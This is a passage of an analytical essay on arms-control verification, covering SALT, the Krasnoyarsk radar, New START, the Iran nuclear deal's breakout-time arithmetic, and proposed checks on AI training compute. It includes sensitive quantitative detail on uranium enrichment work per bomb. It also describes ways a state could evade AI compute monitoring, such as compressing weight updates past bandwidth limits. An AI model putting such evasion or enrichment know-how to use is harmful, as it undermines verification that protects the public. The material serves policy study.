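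SALT I froze land-based launchers at 1,054 on the American side and about 1,600 on the Soviet side, with separate ceilings for submarines. The United States could accept the smaller number because it was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, which the agreement did not restrict. By 1975 it had replaced single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones in 550 silos, adding 1,100 warheads without a new launcher. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, its largest missile, in about 300 silos. According to the Heritage Foundation, American intelligence still did not know in 1987 whether each SS-18 carried ten warheads, fourteen, or more. Across about 300 missiles, the difference between ten and fourteen is about 1,200 warheads, more than the number of American silos.

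Monitoring of launchers worked fairly well. In 1973 American satellites spotted what looked like extra silos at Soviet missile bases. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control posts, and the United States eventually accepted this. The Soviet Union also had to dismantle old launchers as new submarines entered service. It fell behind in 1976, admitted the delay and caught up within months.

In SALT II, negotiators tried to limit multiple warheads by relying on what the other side could observe. They counted every missile of a given type as carrying the most warheads that type had released in any one test flight, because radars and listening posts could follow the tests. Bombers with long-range cruise missiles had to look different from bombers without them. The Heritage Foundation objected that a visible difference could mislead, since a government could change a bomber's appearance without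 changing what it carried.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles able to destroy American forces came after the ABM Treaty, although American officials had expected limits on defences to remove the need for such missiles. He is right that the agreements of 1972 did not stop the arms race, but most of this build-up was lawful because they did not limit what the Soviet Union was building. According to a War on the Rocks review of his work, the political scientist Brendan Green argues that both governments kept competing through arms control and chose the areas where they were strong. SALT I fits this argument well. The United States conceded the lead in launchers but kept its freedom to add warheads, and both sides ended up with vulnerable missiles carrying many warheads, which make it attractive to strike first.

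### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences so that each side could be sure its retaliation would get through. Interceptors are small and quick to produce, but the huge radars that guide them take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward. An inward-facing radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors and might be the first step towards a forbidden nationwide defence.

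Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, describes how Soviet planners chose a site for a radar to close a gap in their warning of missiles from the north-east. A lawful site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred a cheaper site inland, near Krasnoyarsk. The cover story, that the radar would track objects in space, was partly true.

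American satellites found the radar in 1983. The Heritage Foundation says it had gone undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across about 3,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Its position alone showed a violation, but photographs could not establish its purpose. American hardliners thought the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. In a June 1986 report, the CIA concluded, correctly, that the radar was for early warning and that Moscow had chosen the site for its transport links and to save money. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman 2010), a collection of documents from inside the Kremlin, the agency did not release the report until 2000.

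Soviet officials repeated the cover story for years. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, admitted in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to show the radar to members of Congress, American scientists and journalists, who took more than 1,000 photographs. In October Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, but Shultz demanded that he dismantle it.

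A month later the Soviet leadership's arms control group was still planning to bargain over it. In a memo published in translation by the National Security Archive, the group proposed a longer halt if the United States also stopped work on its radars in Britain. As a last resort, it suggested dismantling the equipment in return for a promise that neither side would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Moscow made much the same offer publicly in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington refused and, after a meeting in Geneva broke up, declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone. It also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty.

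Moscow next proposed an international space centre on the site. In September 1989 it finally agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and in October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation". He claimed the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, which Hoffman calls dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining memo two years earlier. Dismantling was under way by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

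Supporters of caps can point out that American satellites found the radar years before it could have operated, and that the Soviet Union never finished it. The ABM Treaty also lasted 12 years after the Soviet Union began dismantling it. Well-known advocates of arms control, including Gerard Smith, publicly called the radar a violation rather than explaining the evidence away.

Critics can reply that a 30-storey radar building escaped notice for a year and a half and that the Soviet Union then lied about it for six years. The United States was also slow to respond. It signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing, and only later made dismantling it a condition of new agreements. Moscow must have known that detection was almost certain, but it expected to lose little by getting caught. The two Soviet experts wrote that nobody at the time imagined that the political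 complications would be so serious.

Being caught in a violation began to hurt Soviet interests once Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons that Washington would not sign while the radar stood. Defending the decision to dismantle it, Shevardnadze told legislators that this would open the way to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The same evidence had achieved little under leaders who wanted such a treaty less.

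### Counting warheads with inspectors

START I, the treaty Gorbachev wanted, was signed in 1991. By then Moscow had accepted on-site inspections, so negotiators could cap warheads as well as launchers. Each type of missile counted as carrying an agreed number of warheads, and inspectors could check that individual missiles carried no more. Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty, says there were more than 1,100 inspections. At the Votkinsk missile plant, inspectors working under START I and the INF Treaty also checked over 100,000 road vehicles and 11,000 railway wagons in 21 years. START I allowed challenge inspections at suspicious sites, but Ifft says they were not needed, and the two sides left them out of New START.

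New START went further and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit, of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, made it harder to keep spare launchers ready for a rapid expansion. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an independent estimate of 1,718 deployed Russian warheads, but this does not show a violation because the estimate includes bomber weapons that the treaty's counting rule left out.

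Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted the objects on its front end, which the hosts could cover to protect the design. They could also use a neutron detector to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not a warhead.

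Ten such checks a year are much more likely to catch widespread cheating than to catch a few extra warheads. If one missile in five carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 50 did, the chance would be 18 percent. No American–Russian treaty has capped warheads in storage, so inspectors could not count those against any limit.

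Inspections did not prevent disputes over what should count. The United States met the limits partly by converting launchers and bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia rejected some of these conversions, including those of 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), Moscow claimed that the United States was therefore 101 over the limit. Both sides knew where the tubes and bombers were but disagreed about whether the conversions were good enough. A complete ban could lead to the same dispute if it let the parties convert launchers instead of destroying them.

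### What the United States knew after inspections stopped

In 2020 the two countries halted New START inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia invoked a clause that temporarily exempted all its sites from inspection. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. He promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped supplying data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. American inspectors did not return before the treaty expired.

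New START therefore became an unplanned experiment in whether a cap could hold without inspectors. The State Department's yearly reports to Congress became less certain, but they never accused Russia of a large violation:

| Year covered | American finding |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Russia complied with the treaty |
| 2022 | The United States could not certify compliance. Russia was probably under 1,550 warheads at the end of the year, and any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
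| 2023 | The United States could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit, but saw no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits |
| 2024 | Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale (high confidence), but may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year |

NTI's *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, stresses that the United States detected no breakout but could not confirm, for three years running, that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. CISAC's *Conversation on high ceilings* notes that before the report on 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry had said Russia's modernization clearly fitted within the treaty's limits. American officials based their estimate on national technical means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They have not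 published the evidence, so outsiders can't judge how large an excess the officials would have missed.

The reports fit the argument that partial limits tolerate small violations. If Russia had 50 warheads too many, it exceeded the cap by 3 percent, which would not have threatened American submarines. The United States did not leave the treaty over this possibility, or even over Russia's refusal to allow inspections, which it formally judged a violation. But American officials could also compare what they saw with a detailed picture of the Russian force, built from years of data gathered before the inspections stopped, though that picture was becoming outdated. Inspections stopped nearly six years before the treaty expired, but the two sides kept exchanging data for about the first three of those years. We can therefore learn little from this record about a cap that starts with neither inspections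 nor data, or about how long New START could have lasted without them.

Russia could have gone well beyond 50. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, as well as hundreds of weapons for bombers. The United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 at sea. Adding these warheads would take months or years, but crews could load the hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles stored at American bomber bases within days or weeks. If both sides did all this, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Each could therefore respond quickly if it discovered a large violation by the other, which gave both a reason to comply even when they distrusted each other.

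### The end of New START

New START could be extended only once, and the United States and Russia did so in 2021. On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without any verification. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered the Russian offer. On the day the treaty expired, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

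American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an informal extension was hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Days later, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no such agreement and the decision was up to the president.

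The American objections to New START mostly concerned weapons it didn't limit, rather than Russian cheating on the warhead limit. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, complained that the treaty left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia has a large lead, and that China was expanding its arsenal without limits. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. If American planners have to prepare for Russia and China fighting together, they no longer see a cap that made the United States equal to Russia alone as sufficient. China refuses to join negotiations until the two larger powers have made deep cuts.

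On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China. He wants all five long-established nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

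No binding limits on American and Russian long-range weapons were in force between October 1977, when SALT I expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. News reports in February were therefore not strictly correct to call this the first time in half a century without such limits. For the first nine years after SALT I expired, both governments said they would keep to SALT limits anyway, and largely did. So Lavrov's promise has a precedent, although both governments made the earlier one.

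### Whether cheating ended the treaties

Undetected cheating couldn't have made the other side leave a treaty, but it could have made the limits meaningless. The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually became public, but no hidden force of long-range missiles has come to light. This is fairly good evidence that there was no large one, since building and operating it would have taken thousands of people.

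Proven or alleged cheating played a larger part, most clearly in SALT II. The Heritage Foundation says doubts about verification helped doom the treaty in the Senate. The Federation of American Scientists points to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, after which President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. Both mattered, and the invasion decided the timing. When Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, he cited Soviet violations. The main charge concerned the SS-25, which Washington considered a forbidden new type of missile and Moscow called an improved version of an old one. Reagan also wanted to expand American forces and had opposed the treaty before he took office, so we can't tell whether he would have kept it if the Soviet Union had complied fully.

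The INF Treaty, a complete ban on one class of missile, is the clearest case in which an accusation of cheating led a government to withdraw. SALT I and START I expired, and the two sides later negotiated replacements. Politics or changing military aims ended the other agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, more than a decade after the Soviet Union had corrected its violation at Krasnoyarsk. New START broke down over Ukraine and then expired while the United States was asking for a treaty that also covered China.

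In *House of cards*, the strategist Colin Gray concluded from earlier treaties that the more reason states have to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. He often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. As Trachtenberg puts it, the United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but doesn't need them, and it can't get useful ones from rivals who want to overturn the existing order. On this view, the caps lasted because they allowed roughly what each side wanted to build anyway.

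Some of the evidence supports him. In 2018 Russia reported 527 deployed missiles and bombers, 173 below New START's limit, so that limit was not holding it back. SALT I allowed the build-up of warheads that both governments wanted. The United States left the ABM Treaty once it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited.

But Gray's argument cannot be tested if every limit that holds is taken as proof that neither side wanted more, so there has to be separate evidence of what each side wanted. The Soviet armed forces wanted the Krasnoyarsk radar and had spent heavily on it, yet Moscow dismantled it to get another treaty. The United States closed four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines to comply with New START, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for reopening them after the treaty expired. American planners would probably not have closed the tubes without the treaty.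 According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries also planned their modernization programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed the New START limits. The cap therefore influenced what they wanted to build, as well as reflecting it.

Gray is more convincing about when governments agree to limits than about whether limits have any effect. Hostility prevented new agreements after 2022, but it did not lead Russia to add the hundreds of warheads it could have loaded. The treaty may explain this, but Russia's fear that the United States would do the same may explain it equally well, and such fear doesn't disappear when a treaty expires. If the two arsenals stay near 1,550 deployed warheads over the next few years, Gray's supporters can argue that the legal limit never restrained them. A rapid increase would suggest that it did. Outsiders will find it harder to tell which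 is happening, because the State Department's annual reports on Russian forces under New START ended with the treaty.

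## Setting a limit by breakout time: the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which they expected would give others more than enough time to detect the attempt and respond. The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, therefore capped the machines and material that determined how fast Iran could produce that uranium.

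The stricter alternative was to ban Iran from enriching any uranium. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* describes how the Obama administration gave up that demand and accepted enrichment on a closely managed timetable. Under a ban, any working centrifuge would have proved a violation. But Iran already had about 18,000 centrifuges, and its engineers knew how to build more. Kahl, in *Inflection Point*, argued that even dismantling everything would not remove that knowledge. He wanted negotiators to make sure Iran could not produce material for a bomb too quickly or too secretly for others to respond in time.

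### From centrifuges to months

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure the effort in *separative work units* (SWU). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, former IAEA official Olli Heinonen estimates that one bomb requires 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, which takes about 5,000 SWU to produce. Each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year.

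The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* uses an average of 0.79 units a year per machine. At that rate, 5,060 machines would do about 4,000 units a year and take 15 months to do 5,000.

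The permitted stock shortens the breakout time, because most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment. The Wisconsin Project assumes a smaller bomb that takes 4,000 units of work starting from natural uranium. Starting from 1,053 kilograms of gas at about 3.5 percent, Iran would need only 955 units, so enriching that gas already took about 3,045. At the same rate, the permitted 300 kilograms took about 870 units. Subtracting those from the 5,000 needed for the larger bomb leaves 4,130 units, or about 12 months of work.

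The result depends on how well the machines run and how much uranium the bomb needs:

| Units per centrifuge each year | Units needed for one bomb | Time from natural uranium | Time if Iran also uses the 300 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 5,000 | 15 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 5,000 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 0.79 | 4,000 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 0.79 | 1,750 | 5 months | 3 months |

The last row is for a bomb with 7 kilograms of uranium in its core instead of the Wisconsin Project's 16. Some experts think moderately skilled designers could build a bomb with that little if they accepted a smaller explosion. The official estimate of one year was therefore for one kind of bomb.

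Before the talks, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). In late 2015 Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges in use and more than 8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas, enough for about seven bombs after further enrichment. The Wisconsin Project calculates that Iran could have made enough material for one bomb in 1.6 months. Cutting the centrifuges to 5,060 but leaving the stock alone would have raised that time only to 2.9 months. Removing the whole stock but leaving 9,000 centrifuges would have raised it to 6.8 months, so both caps were needed to reach a year.

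One weakness of the cap on the stock was that Iran had to keep converting new uranium or sending it abroad to stay below 300 kilograms. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) warned that Iran might stop and blame a technical fault or a late shipment. At 0.79 units per machine, Iran would need about six and a half months to go from 300 to 1,053 kilograms, and less than three more to finish a bomb of the kind the Wisconsin Project assumes. For more than two thirds of that time, the breakout could look like a delivery problem. Inspectors would still see the stock pass 300 kilograms almost at once, so this is mainly a risk if other governments accept the excuse.

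Breakout time also leaves out most of the work of building a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that Iran would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the bomb and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. It also calls it unlikely that any government would risk so much for a single untested bomb. A government that wanted several would need more uranium and more time. These omissions make the one-year figure cautious, but the later steps are easier to hide than enrichment at a known plant, so other governments might not get another chance to intervene once Iran had enough uranium for a bomb.

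### How much of the year detection would use up

If Iran broke the limits openly, Heinonen expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks and its board to need another week or two. If Iran tried to hide the breach, inspectors would depend on dust samples from its plants. The first results would take at least two months, and repeat samples and Iranian explanations at least another month. In March 2015, when press reports suggested that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges, Heinonen feared that other governments might have only three or four months left to act. With a full year of breakout time, the same delay would leave them up to nine months.

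He also warned of a "creep-out", in which a government goes slightly over a limit and waits to see whether anyone objects. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran was supposed to keep its stock of low-enriched gas below 7.5 tonnes. None of the IAEA's reports since then had shown the stock below that level.

### A secret plant

According to *Appendix D*, American intelligence thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret plants than declared ones. The one-year figure therefore covered the less likely route. A secret plant could also be much smaller than Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Heinonen rates a newer Iranian centrifuge, the IR-2m, at 5 units a year. Starting from natural uranium, about 800 of them could produce enough material in a year for one bomb of the kind the Wisconsin Project assumes. About 190 would be enough if Iran could divert 1,053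 kilograms of low-enriched gas from a declared plant, which was an eighth of its stock before the agreement. The 300-kilogram cap left Iran without that much gas to divert, so it helped against secret plants as well as against an open breakout.

Inspectors watched the declared enrichment plants, the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and the supply of uranium from the mines onwards. Anyone building a secret plant would have had to get both machines and uranium past these checks. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which requires fuller reports from governments and gives inspectors broader access beyond declared facilities. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the IAEA's board approved the protocol in 1997, after the agency had missed Iraq's secret programme.

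But checks on the workshops would miss any centrifuge that Iran had built and hidden before the monitoring began. Heinonen therefore wanted inspectors to establish at the start how many centrifuges Iran had and where they all were. He recalled that Russia's centrifuge programme had gone unnoticed for years despite a great intelligence effort, and that Syria's reactor and North Korea's modern centrifuge plant had come as surprises.

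### Expiry dates

The cap on centrifuges was due to end in January 2026 and the cap on the stock in January 2031. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), an American research group led by the physicist David Albright, found that Iran could expand its manufacturing of centrifuges after eight years. After 13 years, it apparently faced no limits on installing two of its advanced models. Albright (2014) had told the Senate that an agreement needed to last about 20 years.

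These dates mattered because of the newer machines. Heinonen cited estimates that the most advanced Iranian models could be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumes that Iran would need a breakout time of about four weeks or less to acquire a weapons capability. That would take about 65,000 IR-1s, or 6,500 machines ten times as efficient. A cap on the number of machines therefore has to fall as they improve to preserve the same breakout time. Caps on AI computing face a similar problem.

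An expiry date can make cheating less attractive in the early years, because a patient government can get the same capacity lawfully by waiting. Supporters could also argue that no other available option would have delayed Iran for as long as ten or fifteen years. But the critics were right that the agreement only postponed the problem. In *Constraining Iran's Future Nuclear Capabilities*, Einhorn and Nephew (2019) opposed the Trump administration's approach to Iran but thought that simply returning to the agreement was not a long-term solution either.

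### What happened after the United States left

Until the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits on uranium. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) judged that Iran was largely complying but pressing against the restrictions. The IAEA did not report a breakout attempt. No secret enrichment plant from those years has come to light either, but that is weaker evidence because such a plant might still be hidden.

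Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. According to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), Iran announced in May 2019 that it would begin to exceed them, and would go further every sixty days unless the remaining parties made up for the American sanctions. It passed the 300-kilogram limit on 1 July. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors could no longer monitor the centrifuge workshops. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) puts Iran's capacity by then at about 16,600 units a year, roughly four times the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s.

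From 2021 Iran also enriched uranium to 60 percent, and by June 2025 it had a stock of 440.9 kilograms. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. By the standard formula, turning a tenth of that stock into one bomb's worth takes only about 75 separative work units, compared with 5,000 from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges could do it in about a week, if Iran rearranged them first.

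Inspectors saw this stock grow. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they were at Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025. Breakout time had given governments a basis for negotiating caps that inspectors could check even with imperfect monitoring, but it could not keep a party in the agreement. The United States was the first to leave, although the year of warning was meant to protect it and its partners. Iran then had much less to lose by exceeding the limits, since the most damaging penalty, American sanctions, was already in force.

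Returning to the agreement would not have restored the full year of breakout time. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, estimated that a revived agreement would give a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran put its extra centrifuges into storage. They work for JINSA, which opposed the agreement, but the Biden administration had also concluded that Iran's programme was too advanced to restore the original breakout time.

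Iran is not known to have tried to produce weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, even when it could have done so within weeks. This suggests that fear of attack, or a preference for staying just short of a bomb, restrained it more than technical difficulty did. We can't tell from the record whether Iran would have kept to the agreement until the caps expired, because the United States left first.

### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions

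On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report, attributes the finding to Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA has never inspected the new plant and does not know exactly where it is, according to Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (2026).

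The 2015 agreement included a prepared penalty, the kind of response Iklé thought deterrence required. If one of the parties complained of serious non-compliance, the suspended UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025, weeks before it was due to expire and more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. The sanctions returned in late September, after a 30-day waiting period. Iran declared the agreement over in October. In November it also ended an arrangement made with Grossi in Cairo to resume inspections.

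A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped all its fieldwork in Iran. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had just inspected the Bushehr power reactor but no other declared nuclear facility. In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls a Council response unlikely because both can veto it.

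By mid-November the agency still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material, which is different from finding that Iran had. Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The United States wants Iran to give up or dilute its enriched uranium. Iran refuses to send any abroad and says it needs the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports.

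Iran also argues that the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose new targets, a case set out in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* by the Iranian news agency ABNA24. This argument would suit a government with something to hide, but it also reflects the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is harder to dismiss after two bombing campaigns against sites that inspectors used to visit. The United States and its European allies reply that no technical obstacle prevents access.

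Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with any confidence. If Iran has only a few hundred working IR-2m centrifuges, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a few weeks if it can recover its uranium enriched to 60 percent, but it would need years if it can't.

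## Checking a cap on AI training compute at declared sites

The Iran agreement limited centrifuges because they determine how fast a country can enrich uranium. Proposals for AI limit computing power for a similar reason, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips. A centrifuge only enriches uranium, and inspectors can tell from dust samples how far the enrichment has gone. Checking how an AI chip has been used is harder, because it can train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and neither use leaves a similar physical trace.

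### What the proposals would limit

The strictest of the main proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and so would any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 would take about a month.

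*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other texts, including proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project recommend a newer plan, which they call Plan A, in their scenario *AI 2040*. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Proposal | Largest lawful training run | Other controls | Effect on frontier training |
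|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and from 16 H100s | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Chips need a licence to operate | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Licences from 10^25 FLOP | Cap |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | No fixed number; a ceiling on what models can do | Nearly all AI chips in audited data centres | Cap that rises, then a pause |

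The two lowest limits are formally caps, because smaller runs stay lawful, but they would stop the training of new frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and consider both only near the frontier. A limit of 10^27 FLOP leaves far more room, because 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach it. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to say exactly which current models such a limit would have stopped.

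Plan A would limit AI models' capabilities instead of their training compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, both governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down nearly all existing ones and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each government could send auditors to the other's sites. They would raise the capability limit together and pause in the mid-2030s, when models match the most gifted people. This limit targets the danger more directly than a FLOP limit does, but it requires capability tests that both governments accept. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still in its early stages and warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify.

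Even MIRI's near-ban would let people keep using existing models, which weakens the usual argument that bans are easier to check. The INF Treaty closed the SS-20's assembly lines and test ranges, so any activity there was suspicious. Under a ban on frontier training, data centres would still run day and night on lawful work, and a forbidden run could use the same buildings, staff and electricity. Inspectors would therefore face much the same problem as they would under a cap.

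### Why the same chips can serve customers and train models

Training means feeding a model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, to reduce those errors. Serving customers, or *inference*, means calculating answers without changing the weights. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that is good at one is usually good at the other.

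In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect limits on a technology with civilian and military uses to be hardest to agree when outsiders cannot easily tell the uses apart and the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI chips. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. This is a version of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms races, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists it among the challenges for AI agreements.

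The secrets at AI training sites are also easier to carry away than those at missile sites. An inspector who copies a file of weights has the model itself, while counting missiles yields only a number. Training code could show a rival how to build a better model, and an army's queries to its models could reveal its plans.

Governments could avoid some of this by making the two uses look different. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can easily carry text for customers, but not the data from a large training run, in which the groups have to keep exchanging updates to the weights.

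Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes. One exchange would be 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days over a link that carries one megabyte a second. Sending ten thousand words of answers every second would use less than a tenth of that link's capacity. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.

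A cheater could try to compress the exchanges, and a hundredfold reduction would cut the two days to about half an hour. Some training methods also exchange corrections less often. Training is shifting toward reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the best of them, so much of the work is inference. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover this later stage of training as well as the first large run.

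### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, but none of the technical layers is complete today.

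| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Declared chips are on site and stay there | What the chips are computing | Yes, given physical access |
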